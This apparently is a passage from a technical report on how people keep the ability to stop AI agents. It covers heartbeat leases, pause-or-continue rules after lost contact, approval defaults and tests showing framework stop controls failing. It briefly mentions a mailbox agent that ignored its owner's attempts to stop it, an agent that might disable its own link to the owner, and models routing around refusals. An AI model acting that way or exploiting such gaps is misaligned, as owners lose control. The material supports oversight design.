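|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 seconds | About 170 a day |
| 2 | 10 seconds | About 1.7 a day |
| 3 | 15 seconds | About 0.017 a day, or one every 58 days |
| 4 | 20 seconds | About one every 16 years |

Requiring each extra miss adds 5 seconds of exposure and cuts false alarms a hundredfold, so a threshold of three or four seems reasonable. That reduction depends on the loss rate, however, and at 5% loss, three misses in a row would produce about two false alarms a day.

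A 15-second lease doesn't quite achieve the three-miss figure. The phone sends the third heartbeat 15 seconds after the last one that got through, and if the third takes slightly longer to arrive than that one did, the lease will already have expired. Two losses and a small variation in delay are then enough for a false alarm, which at 1% loss would happen roughly once a day. *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) identifies this flaw in the common heartbeat scheme, where a heartbeat that arrives quickly starts the timer early and makes a false alarm about the next one more likely. A 16-second lease avoids the flaw by allowing for the 1-second maximum delay, and moves the limits to 17 and 47 seconds.

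Chen and colleagues also found that the common scheme's worst-case detection time is the maximum message delay plus the timeout, the same form as d + L. Their alternative sets each heartbeat's deadline from the time it was due to be sent, so the delay no longer adds to the detection time. The basic version requires synchronized clocks. In their example, 1% of messages are lost, the average delay is 0.02 seconds, and the detector must notice a crash within 30 seconds and make at most one mistake a month on average. Their method gives a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds and a deadline 20.03 seconds after each is sent. An agent that acts every 2 seconds would take about 15 more actions in 30 seconds, so a setting that suits a cluster of servers may be too slow for such an agent.

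All of these figures depend on the assumption that heartbeats are lost independently of one another. Chen and colleagues say in a footnote that this holds in practice only when heartbeats are far enough apart, and that how far depends on the system. Sotoma and Madeira (2003), in *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts*, simulated what happens when losses come in runs, as they often do on long-distance networks. They chose the detector's settings using Chen and colleagues' method and tried 15 combinations of detection time and burst length. With 1% loss, false alarms came more often than the target allowed in 6 of the 15, and with 3% loss in 9. The simulated bursts were harsher than usual because long ones were as likely as short ones, which Sotoma and Madeira say is rare in practice. The simulation is therefore good evidence that a detector can miss its targets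 when losses cluster, but weaker evidence of how often real detectors do.

Phones and laptops lose messages in much longer runs than these. Suppose a phone loses 1% of its heartbeats over a day because it passes through ten dead spots of about 86 seconds each. The loss rate is the same as in the table, but the executor raises ten alarms a day instead of one every 58 days. A laptop that sleeps for eight hours because somebody closed the lid misses 5,760 heartbeats in a row. In either case, once one heartbeat is lost, the next two will almost certainly be lost too.

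Most of these alarms are correct, because the owner couldn't have stopped the agent from a dead spot or a sleeping laptop. But they are still interruptions, and a designer who relied on the 58-day figure would badly underestimate how often they happen. A log of how long each silence lasted would be a much better basis for choosing the lease length than an average loss rate.

### What a heartbeat proves

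A heartbeat proves only that its sender was working, and a person may need much more of the system to work before they can stop the agent. Summer Yue's phone was evidently exchanging messages with her agent while the agent ignored her attempts to stop it, so a lease renewed by that phone would probably have stayed valid throughout.

A bug report from Unity, which makes an editor for building computer games, describes a connection that stayed open while nothing useful could pass through it. A user asked the editor's AI assistant to create a game. The assistant worked for several minutes, then the chat froze on a spinner labelled "reasoning". A program called a relay passed messages between the editor and the cloud service. Before the editor reloads its compiled code, it signals the relay to hold back messages, and the relay resumes when the editor reconnects.

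According to the log, the editor sent this signal at 20:51:57, and the relay blocked all messages to the editor. The new code didn't compile, so the reload never completed and the editor's socket, its end of the network connection, never closed. With the socket still open, the editor never reconnected, and so the relay never lifted the block. The block had no timeout, and the relay had cancelled its fallback when the block began.

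For nearly 12 minutes, until the end of the log, the relay discarded every message meant for the editor. Meanwhile, keepalives (messages that keep a connection open) continued on the cloud side every 15 seconds. The cloud service waited 600 seconds for an answer to one tool call before it timed out. The model then retried the call, and the relay discarded that too. The relay answered pings from the editor but never sent its own, so it could not detect that the editor was stuck.

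The report covers a single session, and its reporter describes the fault as hard to reproduce. The explanation of the cause is labelled only "by CC", though the timestamps support the main sequence of events. The report doesn't mention anyone pressing Stop, and the block affected messages to the editor, so a stop sent from the editor might have got through. The log shows that an interface can receive nothing even while the socket is open and keepalives are regular. The agent's edits also had to pass through the blocked relay, so the fault held back the agent too. If its tools had run elsewhere, it could have kept working while the screen was frozen.

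A frozen web page can also appear healthy to the server, even though clicking Stop would do nothing. This happens because browsers answer the standard pings on a WebSocket, a common type of lasting connection, without running the page's own code. A timer in the page that sends regular messages is a better test, but browsers slow down timers in hidden tabs, which can make a working page seem unresponsive.

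A more informative heartbeat would exercise the parts that a real stop needs. It could work like this:

1. The executor sends the control surface a fresh random number and the identifier of the current run, through the same channel as ordinary updates about the agent's work.
2. The page handles the message in its event loop, the queue in which it also processes clicks, and calls the function behind the Stop button with a flag that marks the call as a test.
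3. That function sends a stop request for the run by the usual route, with the flag and the random number attached.
4. The host checks the sender and matches the request to the run, as it would for a real stop, and passes it to the executor's stop handler.
5. The handler checks the number and, because of the flag, renews the lease instead of stopping the run. It counts the new lease from the moment the executor sent the number.

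In the Unity case, the relay would have discarded the first message along with the others, and the lease would have expired within seconds. The probe would also fail if the page had frozen or held the identifier of an old run, or if the host rejected stop requests. The probe has to use the ordinary channel, because a special ping that bypassed the relay's block would have succeeded even while the relay was discarding ordinary messages.

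With the flag, a fault could make the handler treat a real stop as a test. The safer default is to stop the run whenever the flag is missing, damaged or attached to a number that the executor didn't issue. A bug would then be more likely to end a run by mistake than to let it continue after its owner tries to stop it.

Even this probe doesn't test the button itself or the final cancellation. It calls the function behind the button, so it wouldn't detect that the button was hidden or disabled unless the page checked that separately. The handler also doesn't cancel anything during the probe, so only a test that actually stops a run can show that a running command would be terminated.

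The probe also doesn't show that anyone is there to press the button. The mailbox owner started the agent at the keyboard and may have left that window open. The window would answer every probe, because its connection never leaves the computer, even if the owner were in a tunnel with no signal on their phone. The executor should therefore accept renewals only from the control surface the person is currently using, which in this example is the phone.

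## Should an agent pause or continue when it loses contact?

When a lease runs out, the executor can no longer confirm that a person could stop the agent, so the harness needs a rule for whether the agent continues. Cloudflare's framework lets a turn finish by default after the browser disconnects. But Gumloop, whose agents people direct from a web page, stops execution if its server can't reconnect within about 30 seconds, and marks the session as failed, according to its *My Agent Looks Stuck or Still Processing After a Power Outage*. The conversation and files are saved, so the user can refresh the page and send a new message to continue.

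### The case for continuing

People hand long tasks to an agent so they can leave and do something else. In *Cursor often stuck after git-commit*, a thread on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, one user mentions leaving the editor's agent to work for 30 to 40 minutes. If an agent paused whenever its owner's phone lost signal, the owner would have to stay in range for the work to continue.

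Even a connected owner may be asleep, and one who spends 86 seconds in a dead spot probably wouldn't have looked at the phone during that time. An outage prevents only the corrections the owner would have made, and in most short outages the owner wouldn't have made any.

Pausing can also cause harm. It can leave files half moved or a customer partly refunded, and some jobs, such as copying data off a failing disk, get riskier the longer they are delayed. If losing the connection stops the agent, anyone who can cut the connection can stop the agent, which is a serious weakness in one that watches for intruders. People also tend to turn off safeguards that interrupt them too often. Joshi reports that harmless approval requests pushed people towards a harness's most permissive mode, although he saw this only once.

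### The case for pausing

An agent that has misunderstood its task can repeat the same mistake until somebody corrects it, as Summer Yue's mailbox agent may have done. The damage depends on how long nobody can intervene, which is unknown when an outage begins.

A pause also keeps more options open. If the agent waits today, it can still delete a letter tomorrow, but it can't recall an e-mail it has already sent.

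The agent may have caused the loss of contact itself. If it has access to the home computer, it could have changed the firewall, filled the disk or ended the process that relays messages to the phone. In those cases the agent is more likely than usual to be doing something wrong, so an estimate of the risk based on its ordinary error rate would be too low.

People may give permission on the assumption that they can withdraw it. An owner who lets an agent delete mail while they watch on a phone hasn't necessarily agreed to unsupervised deletion. Joshi's list of corner cases includes a chat with broad permissions that keeps running after the person leaves.

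Much of the disagreement is about how much harm a reachable person would have prevented and how much is lost by stopping and restarting. Both can be put into a simple calculation.

### A break-even time

This cost model uses invented numbers for illustration. Suppose an agent takes 60 actions an hour, and 1 in 1,000 does $500 of harm that a reachable owner would have prevented. Continuing without contact then costs $30 an hour in expected harm. Pausing avoids that harm but costs $10 an hour in delayed work. The net cost of continuing, r, is therefore $20 an hour. Each pause also has a fixed cost, K, of $2 for saving the agent's state and restarting it.

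The break-even time is K/r, which is 2/20 of an hour, or six minutes. Continuing is cheaper than pausing at once only if the outage is shorter than that. Since the length of the outage is unknown in advance, the executor can continue for six minutes and then pause. The table shows the expected cost of each choice in excess of the $10 an hour that an idle agent would cost throughout the outage.

| Length of outage | Continue throughout | Pause at once | Pause after six minutes | Best choice in hindsight |
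|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $0.33 | $2 | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| 6 minutes | $2 | $2 | $4 | $2 |
| 1 hour | $20 | $2 | $4 | $2 |
| 8 hours | $160 | $2 | $4 | $2 |

If an agent pauses at the break-even time, when continuing has lost as much as pausing would, its total loss is at most twice that of the best choice. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who must decide when to stop renting skis and buy a pair without knowing how many days they will ski. Karlin, Manasse and colleagues, in *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems*, apply it to a program waiting for a resource that another program is using. The program can keep checking, which uses more processor time the longer it waits, or suspend itself, which uses a fixed amount. If it suspends itself once checking has used that amount, it uses at most twice the minimum. They state that no rule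 without randomness can guarantee a better ratio. Choosing the moment at random can lower the guaranteed ratio to about 1.58 on average, provided the length of the wait doesn't depend on the random choice.

A paused agent still costs money every hour, unlike skis the skier has bought. Cui and Dinitz (2025) study this version of the problem, in which a lower running cost remains after the switch, in *Controlling tail risk in two-slope ski rental*. Including the idling cost lowers the worst ratio in the example. In an outage of exactly six minutes, the rule costs $5 in total and the best choice costs $3.

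A rule based on how long outages usually last can cost less than the six-minute rule. For example, if 95% of outages last one minute and the rest last eight hours, pausing just after one minute would cost about $0.43 per outage on average, compared with $0.52 for pausing after six. Karlin and colleagues also analyse rules that adapt to past waits.

The result depends heavily on numbers that few people know. An agent that has completed 1,000 actions without harm could still have a true harm rate of about 3 in 1,000, by the usual statistical rule for events not yet observed. At that rate, the break-even time falls from six minutes to 90 seconds. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would be $3 an hour, less than the cost of idling, so under the model the agent would never pause.

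### Why averages mislead for irreversible actions

The agent in the example takes six actions in six minutes. There is about a 99.4% chance that none of them does any harm, and about a 0.6% chance of a loss of $500 or more. A company that runs thousands of such agents will have losses close to the average and can reasonably plan for them.

Now suppose that one action in a million does $500,000 of harm. The expected harm is still $30 an hour and the break-even time is still six minutes, but one such loss might put a small firm out of business before its losses average out. The guarantee of paying at most twice the minimum applies to expected costs and doesn't limit the harm a single action can do.

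The model also treats mistakes as independent, with each one doing a separate $500 of harm. But an agent that has misunderstood its instructions may take dozens of harmful actions in a row during an outage. Some losses also have no sensible price because money can't reverse them, such as the loss of the only copy of a letter from someone who has died.

When an action can't be undone, a better rule is to ask whether it can wait until contact returns. It usually can, and in that case even a small chance of severe harm is a good reason to delay it.

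### Different rules for different actions

A harness can let the agent continue harmless work while holding back the actions that most need supervision.

| Type of action | Example in the mailbox | Rule after contact is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Read | List the subject lines | Continue |
| Reversible write | Move a newsletter to a folder | Continue for a grace period |
| Irreversible action | Send an e-mail or delete one permanently | Start none |

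Reading usually does so little harm that stopping it would cost more than it saved. For reversible writes, the harm is the cost of finding and undoing mistakes. If the agent makes 60 changes an hour, 1 in 50 is wrong, and each mistake costs $15 to fix, the expected harm is $18 an hour. Subtracting the $10 an hour that idling costs leaves r at $8 an hour. With K still at $2, the grace period is 15 minutes. A separate limit on the number of changes would guard against bulk commands.

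Irreversible actions get no grace period, but the executor could still start an irreversible action after losing contact if the lease hasn't run out. To prevent this, the harness can require a fresh reply from the phone immediately before each irreversible action. This amounts to a zero-length lease, which would be too slow to use for every action, but the delay is probably acceptable for the few that nobody can undo.

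The agent can often replace an irreversible action with a reversible one, such as writing a draft instead of sending an e-mail, or moving a message to a review folder instead of deleting it. The owner then returns to a list of prepared actions, and the agent has lost little working time.

All of this depends on the harness sorting actions correctly. Even reading can do harm, since a request for a web page can carry private data in its address. Joshi warns that a repository (the folder holding a project and its history) can make a seemingly read-only command run a program. He would let a command run without asking only if the harness interprets every character exactly as the shell (the program that executes it) would. His own harness doesn't yet do this. An action the harness can't classify should therefore count as irreversible.

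### Safe places to stop

An agent is in a safe state if its work can be left unattended until somebody is available, with no growing harm except the delay, and that person can then either finish the work or undo it. For example, a mailbox agent that has sorted 200 of 500 newsletters is in a safe state because the remaining 300 can stay where they are.

A database migration, which changes how a database stores its contents, often can't be paused safely partway through. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's 10,000 customer addresses from an old table to a new one, 100 at a time, and deletes each batch from the old table after copying it. The agent will switch the shop's website to the new table after moving all the addresses. If the agent pauses after 4,000, the website still reads from the old table and can't find those customers' addresses, so more orders fail every hour. If the migration has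 also locked the old table so that other programs can't change it, the shop can't register new customers either.

Stopping here makes K much larger in the cost model. If restoring service costs $200, the break-even time rises from six minutes to ten hours, but that is a poor reason to let a possibly faulty migration run that long. The agent should either finish the move or reverse it, so that a pause costs only $2. Databases can reverse a group of changes automatically if the program made them as a single transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all.

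The safer design is to copy all the addresses first and leave the old ones in place. If the agent records any addresses that change during the copying, it can pause after any batch without affecting the website. When the copying is finished, the agent switches the website to the new table. It deletes the old addresses only after a person confirms that the new table works.

If part of a job can't stop halfway, the harness should check for contact before that part begins. The owner also has to agree beforehand which steps the agent may complete without contact, and how long it may take. Otherwise, a fail-closed pause would break the work it was meant to protect, or an agent could keep claiming it had one more step to finish.

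### Runs that nobody is watching

Some runs begin without a person present, such as when a schedule starts one at 3 a.m. or another program starts one when a file arrives. Joshi calls a turn watched if a person is there to answer questions and unwatched otherwise. He proposes counting a turn as watched only if a message that started it is marked as sent by a person.

The mark applies to a single turn because a mark on the whole chat would remain after the person stopped watching. One message in the afternoon would make the 3 a.m. run count as watched. The harness also sends messages of its own, for example to resume work when a usage limit resets hours later. By default, Joshi doesn't count these as a person being present, with a short list of exceptions for messages that continue an interrupted turn.

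Under his rule, the harness immediately refuses any action that would need approval during an unwatched turn, and explains that nobody is there to approve it. If the harness opened an approval request instead, the request could wait forever. If it approved the action itself, whoever wrote the text the agent was reading could use the owner's authority. For example, a scheduled agent might read a web page containing hidden instructions to upload private files, and in the most permissive mode it could run commands and reach the network with nobody there to object.

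After a refusal, the agent can do other work or report what it could not do. Joshi recommends stating in the refusal who or what refused and that the action did not happen, because models may look for a way around a refusal that omits this. He leaves open whether a model would still retry the action in a different form.

This rule creates extra work for people, who have to redesign automated jobs to finish without asking or write rules in advance that permit specific actions. Joshi marks both the definition of a watched turn and the immediate refusal as "Believed", meaning he has reasoned them through or seen them in part but has no complete passing test.

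A mark set when the turn begins can't show that the owner later lost their connection, for example in a tunnel, so the harness also needs the lease. When the lease expires, the turn is temporarily unsupervised. Its owner will probably return, so it makes sense to keep an approval request open for them. A run that never had anyone present should refuse the request instead.

### When nobody answers an approval request

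A harness can do three things with an approval request that nobody answers.

| Default | Where it works well | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deny after a time limit | The agent has other work, or nobody is coming | The harness refuses something the person would have approved |
| Wait | The person will return and the agent is in a safe state | The run stalls, perhaps indefinitely |
| Proceed after a time limit | The action is reversible and the person agreed to this rule beforehand | The harness treats a dead phone as consent |

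Joshi recorded how five harnesses handle approvals, and four of them wait indefinitely. He didn't record their versions, so this is a rough indication of common practice. His own rule is that a running harness never answers for the person, and he suggests sending one reminder after a delay. The rule is consistent with refusing actions that need approval during unwatched turns, because the harness never opens a request in those turns.

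Proceeding by default is especially risky after a lost connection. A message such as "I'll archive these in ten minutes unless you object" gives the owner a choice only if they receive it and can reply. If the owner's phone is offline, silence doesn't indicate what they want. A harness that uses this default should start the ten minutes only after the phone confirms it has displayed the message, and cancel the countdown if contact is lost.

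A fourth outcome is that the harness loses track of the request. In *Cursor often stuck after git-commit*, a user says an agent froze after commands, once for about an hour, and suspects this happens when they don't click Approve in time. Cursor's support staff confirmed this in one case, where nobody approved the agent's request to run git add (a command that selects file changes to save) in time. The agent then lost track of the approval and hung for about eight minutes, until the connection timed out. Terminal commands had no time limit that would let the agent recover, unlike other tools such as the one that switches modes.

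The trace covers one request, so we can't tell from it how often this happened, but it shows that an unrelated network timeout may act as the default if designers don't set one. The user objected that eight minutes was too short for somebody who leaves for 30 to 40 minutes, and asked for a Retry button that would return to the same approval. A harness can support this by storing the request separately from the connection. Before acting on a late approval, the harness should check that the files or messages involved haven't changed.

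### Lost-link rules for drones and trains

Drone operators have to plan for lost contact because a drone can't simply stop in the air. *UAS Lost Link*, a notice from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines a lost link procedure as preprogrammed or predetermined measures that keep the aircraft operating safely. If the link can't be established, the flight has to be terminated.

Under the agency's more specific instructions for air traffic controllers, in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, the procedure should at least give the drone's route, altitudes, the points where it will circle, communications procedures, and places to end the flight if recovery isn't feasible. Controllers must have this information available. According to *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, the drone's behavior must also be predictable for other aircraft, and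 the procedure must get the drone safely to the ground even if conditions such as the weather change.

A drone that follows such a procedure switches to a plan that people approved before take-off, rather than pausing or continuing its mission. An agent could do the same by finishing the current batch, releasing any locks, saving its state and waiting. That would be safer than letting it improvise, because improvising relies on the judgement that the absent person was supposed to check.

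The comparison with drones fails in other ways. An agent can usually stop where it is, which a drone can't, so lost-link rules for aircraft don't justify letting an agent continue its task. A drone's possible movements are also much easier to list in advance than the effects of an agent that can run any command. And air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft away from a drone's planned route, but no one similarly protects the people an agent might e-mail.

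A vigilance device on a train checks that the driver is alert by requiring a response at intervals, and applies the brakes if none comes. The equivalent for an agent would be a regular prompt asking the owner to confirm that they are still there. This could detect an absent owner even when the phone's connection is working.

But a train driver's job is to stay at the controls, while an agent's owner may have delegated the task so they could leave. Frequent prompts would defeat that purpose, and the owner might soon tap them without looking at the agent's work. An abrupt stop is also a much worse default for an agent halfway through a migration than braking is for a train, which can usually stand safely on the track. A presence check makes more sense just before an irreversible action, when the owner has something specific to inspect.

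## Why do actions still take effect after a stop?

A harness can pause or cancel an agent without stopping an action that has already started. Many developers build agents on a framework, a library that supplies the agent loop, approval gates and cancel function, so a weakness in the framework's stop controls can affect every agent built on it. In July 2026, Khan published tests of six open-source frameworks. All six let an action take effect when their stop controls should have prevented it.

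### Four guarantees that a stop implies

Khan states the ordinary meaning of these controls in four clauses. The "caller" in the last clause is whatever started the run and receives its result, such as the program behind the owner's phone chat.

1. **Approval.** None of the run's gated actions takes effect between the pause and the person's decision.
2. **Rejection.** An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
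3. **Resume.** Each action takes effect at most once, however often the run pauses and resumes.
4. **Cancellation and timeout.** Once the caller has seen the stop, nothing further from the run takes effect.

The clauses cover only what must not happen. They don't guarantee that a waiting action ever gets a decision or that anyone can undo an action that has already taken effect.

The case for this implied contract rests on what people reasonably infer. The documentation for LangGraph, one of the six frameworks, describes its approval feature as a way to "pause graph execution", and the graph is the whole workflow, not just one branch. The maintainers of a framework also opened an issue about the lack of a barrier when several approvals are pending at once. But LangGraph's documentation also states that work is repeated on resume, which is one of the behaviors that break the contract, and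 it is hard to call a documented behavior a broken promise. Khan leaves it to the maintainers to say which gaps are bugs and which are deliberate.

### Small workflows without a model

For each trial, he wrote the smallest workflow that could show one failure, using ordinary functions in place of a model's decisions. Each action added a line to a log at its commit point, so the log showed when the action took effect and how many times. He decided what would count as a failure before running each trial, so each result was a yes or a no.

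Leaving out the model removes the main source of randomness, so the same workflow should give the same result every time. Khan reports identical results in at least three computing environments. However, these trials can't show how often a real agent would run into the failure.

He chose the frameworks because they schedule work differently. LangGraph runs a workflow in steps and starts all the branches due in a step at the same time. LangGraph.js is its JavaScript version. LlamaIndex Workflows reacts to events, and Microsoft Agent Framework passes messages between parts of a program. The OpenAI Agents SDK can run several tool calls from one model reply in parallel. CrewAI hands tasks to a group of agents with assigned roles.

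### An approval pause that holds one branch

Suppose the mailbox agent's model returns two tool calls, one to permanently delete a letter from a friend and one to send the friend a reply. Only the deletion needs the owner's approval.

1. The framework starts both calls in the same step, on separate branches.
2. The deletion branch reaches its approval gate and suspends itself.
3. The e-mail branch has no gate, so it sends the reply.
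4. The step ends. The framework reports that the run is paused and passes on the approval request.
5. The owner reads the request, realizes that the agent has misunderstood the letter, and taps Deny. The letter is safe, but the friend already has the reply.

Khan calls this a sibling leak, and it occurred in all five frameworks that have an approval gate before an action runs. A quicker answer from the owner wouldn't help, because the second branch finishes before the framework returns control to any program that could deliver the decision. When he tested this with a real web request to a test server on his own machine, the request arrived 512 milliseconds before the rejection, a gap set by his script. When he varied the pause from zero to two seconds in LangGraph, the action took effect during the pause in all 20 repetitions at every length.

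He also generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them in LangGraph, in case a quirk in the hand-written ones had caused the leak. Each random workflow had three to eight units of work, including one approval gate and one to three actions.

| Where the action was | Took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| On another branch, in the same step as the gate | 577 of 577 |
| On another branch, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
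| Behind the gate | 0 of 363 |

The leak appears to depend only on whether LangGraph had scheduled the action for the same step as the gate, as there were no exceptions in any row. The framework finishes that step and then starts nothing new. A developer using LangGraph could therefore protect an action by placing it behind the gate or moving it to a later step. The sweep didn't cover the other frameworks, which schedule work differently.

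The last row also limits what the study shows. Khan defends his contract with the example of a developer who requires approval before a refund and expects the refund to wait. In the sweep, every action behind the gate waited, and the actions that leaked were beside it, with no gate of their own. An approval gate in LangGraph therefore seems to hold back the action it guards, but it doesn't pause the rest of the run.

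Whether that counts as a defect depends on what the person believes is on hold. A developer who wanted approval only for deletions got what they asked for, but an owner whose phone shows "paused" will probably assume that the agent is doing nothing. If a harness used the framework's approval feature as a fail-closed pause after losing contact, other actions in the current step could still go ahead.

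The second clause fails because the first does. Rejecting the plan can't recall a reply that has already been sent, so the study doesn't treat late rejection as a separate fault.

### An action that runs again on resume

A framework that pauses for a long time has to record where it stopped. LangGraph records this by node (a single function in the workflow) and resumes by rerunning the interrupted node from its first line.

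Suppose a node e-mails the friend to say that the owner is tidying old letters, then asks the owner whether to delete this one and suspends. When the owner approves an hour later, LangGraph restarts the node from the top, so the node sends the same e-mail again, even though the owner did nothing wrong and the agent followed its instructions. The node then reaches the question, finds the saved answer and deletes the letter.

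Both the Python and the JavaScript versions of LangGraph repeated the action in Khan's trials. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK did not, because they keep a record of completed work and use it when they resume. In all 1,000 random workflows, the node containing the gate ran again, but each action that had already finished in its own node took effect only once. A developer using LangGraph can therefore avoid repeating the e-mail by sending it from a separate node before the one containing the gate.

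A crash can cause repetition even when the developer has done this. Khan reported a fault in how LangGraph saves progress in its "sync" mode. The framework doesn't ensure that it stores a finished task's results before it stores the checkpoint that replaces them. If the program crashes between the two writes, it may repeat the task after a restart on one computer but not on another. Several other developers reproduced the duplicated action. Anyone who stops an agent by killing its process and later resumes the run faces this risk, because the kill may come between the two writes.

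### A cancelled action that arrives anyway

An orphaned action usually begins with a blocking tool, a function that doesn't return until its work is finished. If the agent's loop ran this function directly, the rest of the program would freeze, including the code that listens for a stop. Frameworks therefore run it on a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the same program.

1. The loop hands the e-mail function to a worker thread and waits for the result.
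2. The owner presses Stop, and the framework cancels the run.
3. Cancellation interrupts the waiting loop. The caller receives a cancellation error, and the phone shows that the agent has stopped.
4. The worker thread has received nothing. It continues to its next line and sends the e-mail.

All five Python frameworks failed this test. Asynchronous tools give the program regular points at which to interrupt them, and cancelling them worked in LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In LangGraph.js, even an asynchronous tool completed its action after the framework had acknowledged the cancellation, because JavaScript usually represents pending work as a promise, which can't be interrupted from outside.

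Two tools that look the same to the owner can therefore respond differently to Stop. The deletion tool might stop and the e-mail tool might not, depending only on how a programmer wrote each function. Even if a tool is asynchronous, cancelling it can't recall a request that has already reached the mail company.

Later releases have the same division. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing failures among groups of agents, compares the built-in controls of newer versions. According to it, version 0.24.0 of the OpenAI Agents SDK cancels asynchronous tools at their next interruption point but leaves synchronous ones running. CrewAI 1.15.28 has no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and the number of iterations.

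Tools on other machines may also keep working after a stop. *Airlock* notes that under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, a tool server may ignore a cancellation and "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, also does not guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. A harness can follow either standard correctly and still be unable to confirm to its owner that the work has stopped.

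Joshi's Ctrl-C trials show a similar failure with a separate process instead of a thread. The conversation log recorded the command as aborted, but it ran to its end in all three trials. The harness waited for the command and exited after about 30 seconds with code 0, which by convention means success, so the exit code would have indicated a normal finish to any script that had launched the harness.

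In 15 of 88 runs in the same non-interactive mode, processes started by tools were still running one second after the harness exited. Joshi didn't measure how long they lasted, so some may have been about to end anyway. Builders can prevent orphaned processes more easily than orphaned threads, because an operating system can kill a separate process, but Python has no supported way to force a single thread to stop.

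### A timeout that ends only the waiting

A timeout can fail in the same way as a manual cancellation. The loop gives the e-mail function 30 seconds. At 30 seconds the framework stops waiting and reports a timeout, but the worker thread is still trying to reach a slow mail server. At 40 seconds the server answers, and the e-mail goes out.

A tool call that keeps running after a timeout is arguably worse than one that keeps running after a cancellation, because the agent's run may still be active. A model that receives a timeout error will often try again, and if the call was sending an e-mail, the recipient then gets it twice.

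The frameworks differed most on timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no timeout setting for a whole run in the versions tested, so Khan put a deadline around the run from outside, and the action still took effect after the deadline. LangGraph.js also failed, while LlamaIndex Workflows passed. The OpenAI Agents SDK cancelled asynchronous tools cleanly and rejected timeouts on synchronous ones, which may annoy developers but is better than accepting a timeout that doesn't work.

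CrewAI delivered its timeout error only after the slow tool had finished and its action had taken effect. It technically passed the test, because nothing happened after the caller saw the error. But the caller waited past the deadline and then received an error that most people would take to mean the action hadn't happened.

Joshi recorded a false timeout in one run of his own harness. The harness reported that a command with a three-second limit had "timed out after 3s", but the command kept running and completed its side effect. The turn lasted 45 seconds.

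A limit of this kind also undermines the lease calculation, which assumes that the harness enforces C, the maximum time a tool call can run. A designer who relied on that setting and assumed C was three seconds would have been wrong by tens of seconds.

### Results by framework

The table shows whether an action took effect when Khan's contract says it shouldn't have.

| Framework and version | During an approval pause | Twice after a resume | After a cancellation | After a reported timeout |
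|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Thread: yes. Asynchronous: no | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Thread: yes. Asynchronous: no result | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Thread: yes. Asynchronous: no | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Thread: yes. Asynchronous: no | No, and it refuses timeouts on synchronous tools |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No gate to test | No result | Thread: yes. Asynchronous: no result | No, but the error comes only after the effect |
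| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Asynchronous: yes | Yes |

Khan leaves CrewAI out of the approval count because it has no approval gate and asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run. The count is therefore five failures among five frameworks rather than six. LangGraph.js shares its design with LangGraph, so the five frameworks represent four independent designs. For an owner, giving feedback after a tool has run is hardly better than having a gate that some actions get past. According to *Airlock*, the newer CrewAI release still puts human review after execution. It does let developers run their own check before each tool call, but some errors in that check let the call go ahead.

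These failures are avoidable. Three frameworks avoid repeating work, and two handle timeouts properly in at least some configurations. However, no framework with an approval gate held back the action alongside the one awaiting approval. Preventing that would require either making such actions wait for each other, which loses some of the speed of running them in parallel, or adding a separate check just before each action takes effect.

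### The same tests on Temporal

Developers who want more reliable agents are often advised to build on a durable-execution engine, which records a program's progress so that the program can survive crashes. Khan ran the same four tests on one such engine, Temporal (server version 1.31.2, Python SDK version 1.30.0). Temporal calls a unit of work, such as sending an e-mail, an "activity". Khan turned off automatic retries so that they couldn't produce duplicates of their own.

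Temporal avoids repeating completed work. In one test, the program was shut down while it was waiting for approval, the decision was delivered, and a new program rebuilt its state from the full history. The earlier action took effect only once, because Temporal reads a completed activity's result from its records instead of running the activity again.

Approval pauses in Temporal worked no better than in the agent frameworks. While one branch waited for a decision, an activity on another branch took effect. Khan doesn't call this a broken contract, because nothing in Temporal's documentation implies that one waiting branch should hold up the others.

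Temporal documents that a running activity can receive a cancellation only through the replies to its heartbeats. A blocking activity that sent no heartbeats therefore completed its action even after the cancellation was visible to the caller. When the same activity sent heartbeats, it received the cancellation and did not perform the action.

The comparison isolates the effect of heartbeats, because nothing else changed. But a heartbeat helps only if the activity sends it before its commit point and stops when the response reports a cancellation. An activity that sends one every ten seconds could keep working for almost ten seconds after a cancellation. An activity that deletes 500 messages in a single request can't send one partway through. A tool that deletes the messages in groups of ten and sends a heartbeat after each group would lose far fewer messages.

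Timeouts also failed to stop actions on Temporal. An activity that ran past its deadline took effect after the caller had received the timeout, and Temporal's log recorded the late completion.

### How often models trigger the approval leak

The approval leak needs a particular combination of parallel actions, so its frequency depends partly on how often models produce that combination. Khan wrote ten tasks, gave each one 100 times to each of several models, and counted the replies that combined a consequential call, such as a transfer, with at least one harmless lookup. GPT-4o produced the combination in 14% of the runs in which it made the consequential call, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. The rates varied widely between tasks. In a clean-up task, GPT-4o produced it in 75 of 100 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in none. In a transfer task, Sonnet 4.6 produced it in 34 of 100 runs and GPT-4o in none.

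The service that connects a developer to a model can also change how often the model combines the calls. Through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, Llama 3.3 70B almost never combined them. Through another provider, Together, the same model did so in 64 of 769 usable runs, and in 57 of 63 runs on the clean-up task. Caution therefore doesn't explain the low figure through OpenRouter. When Khan removed the consequential tool as a control, leaving no reason for caution, Llama still didn't combine two harmless lookups through OpenRouter, although GPT-4o usually did.

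He then connected live models to LangGraph and gave them the three tasks most likely to cause the problem. In 215 of 1,200 runs, or about 18%, the consequential action took effect during the approval pause.

| Model | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
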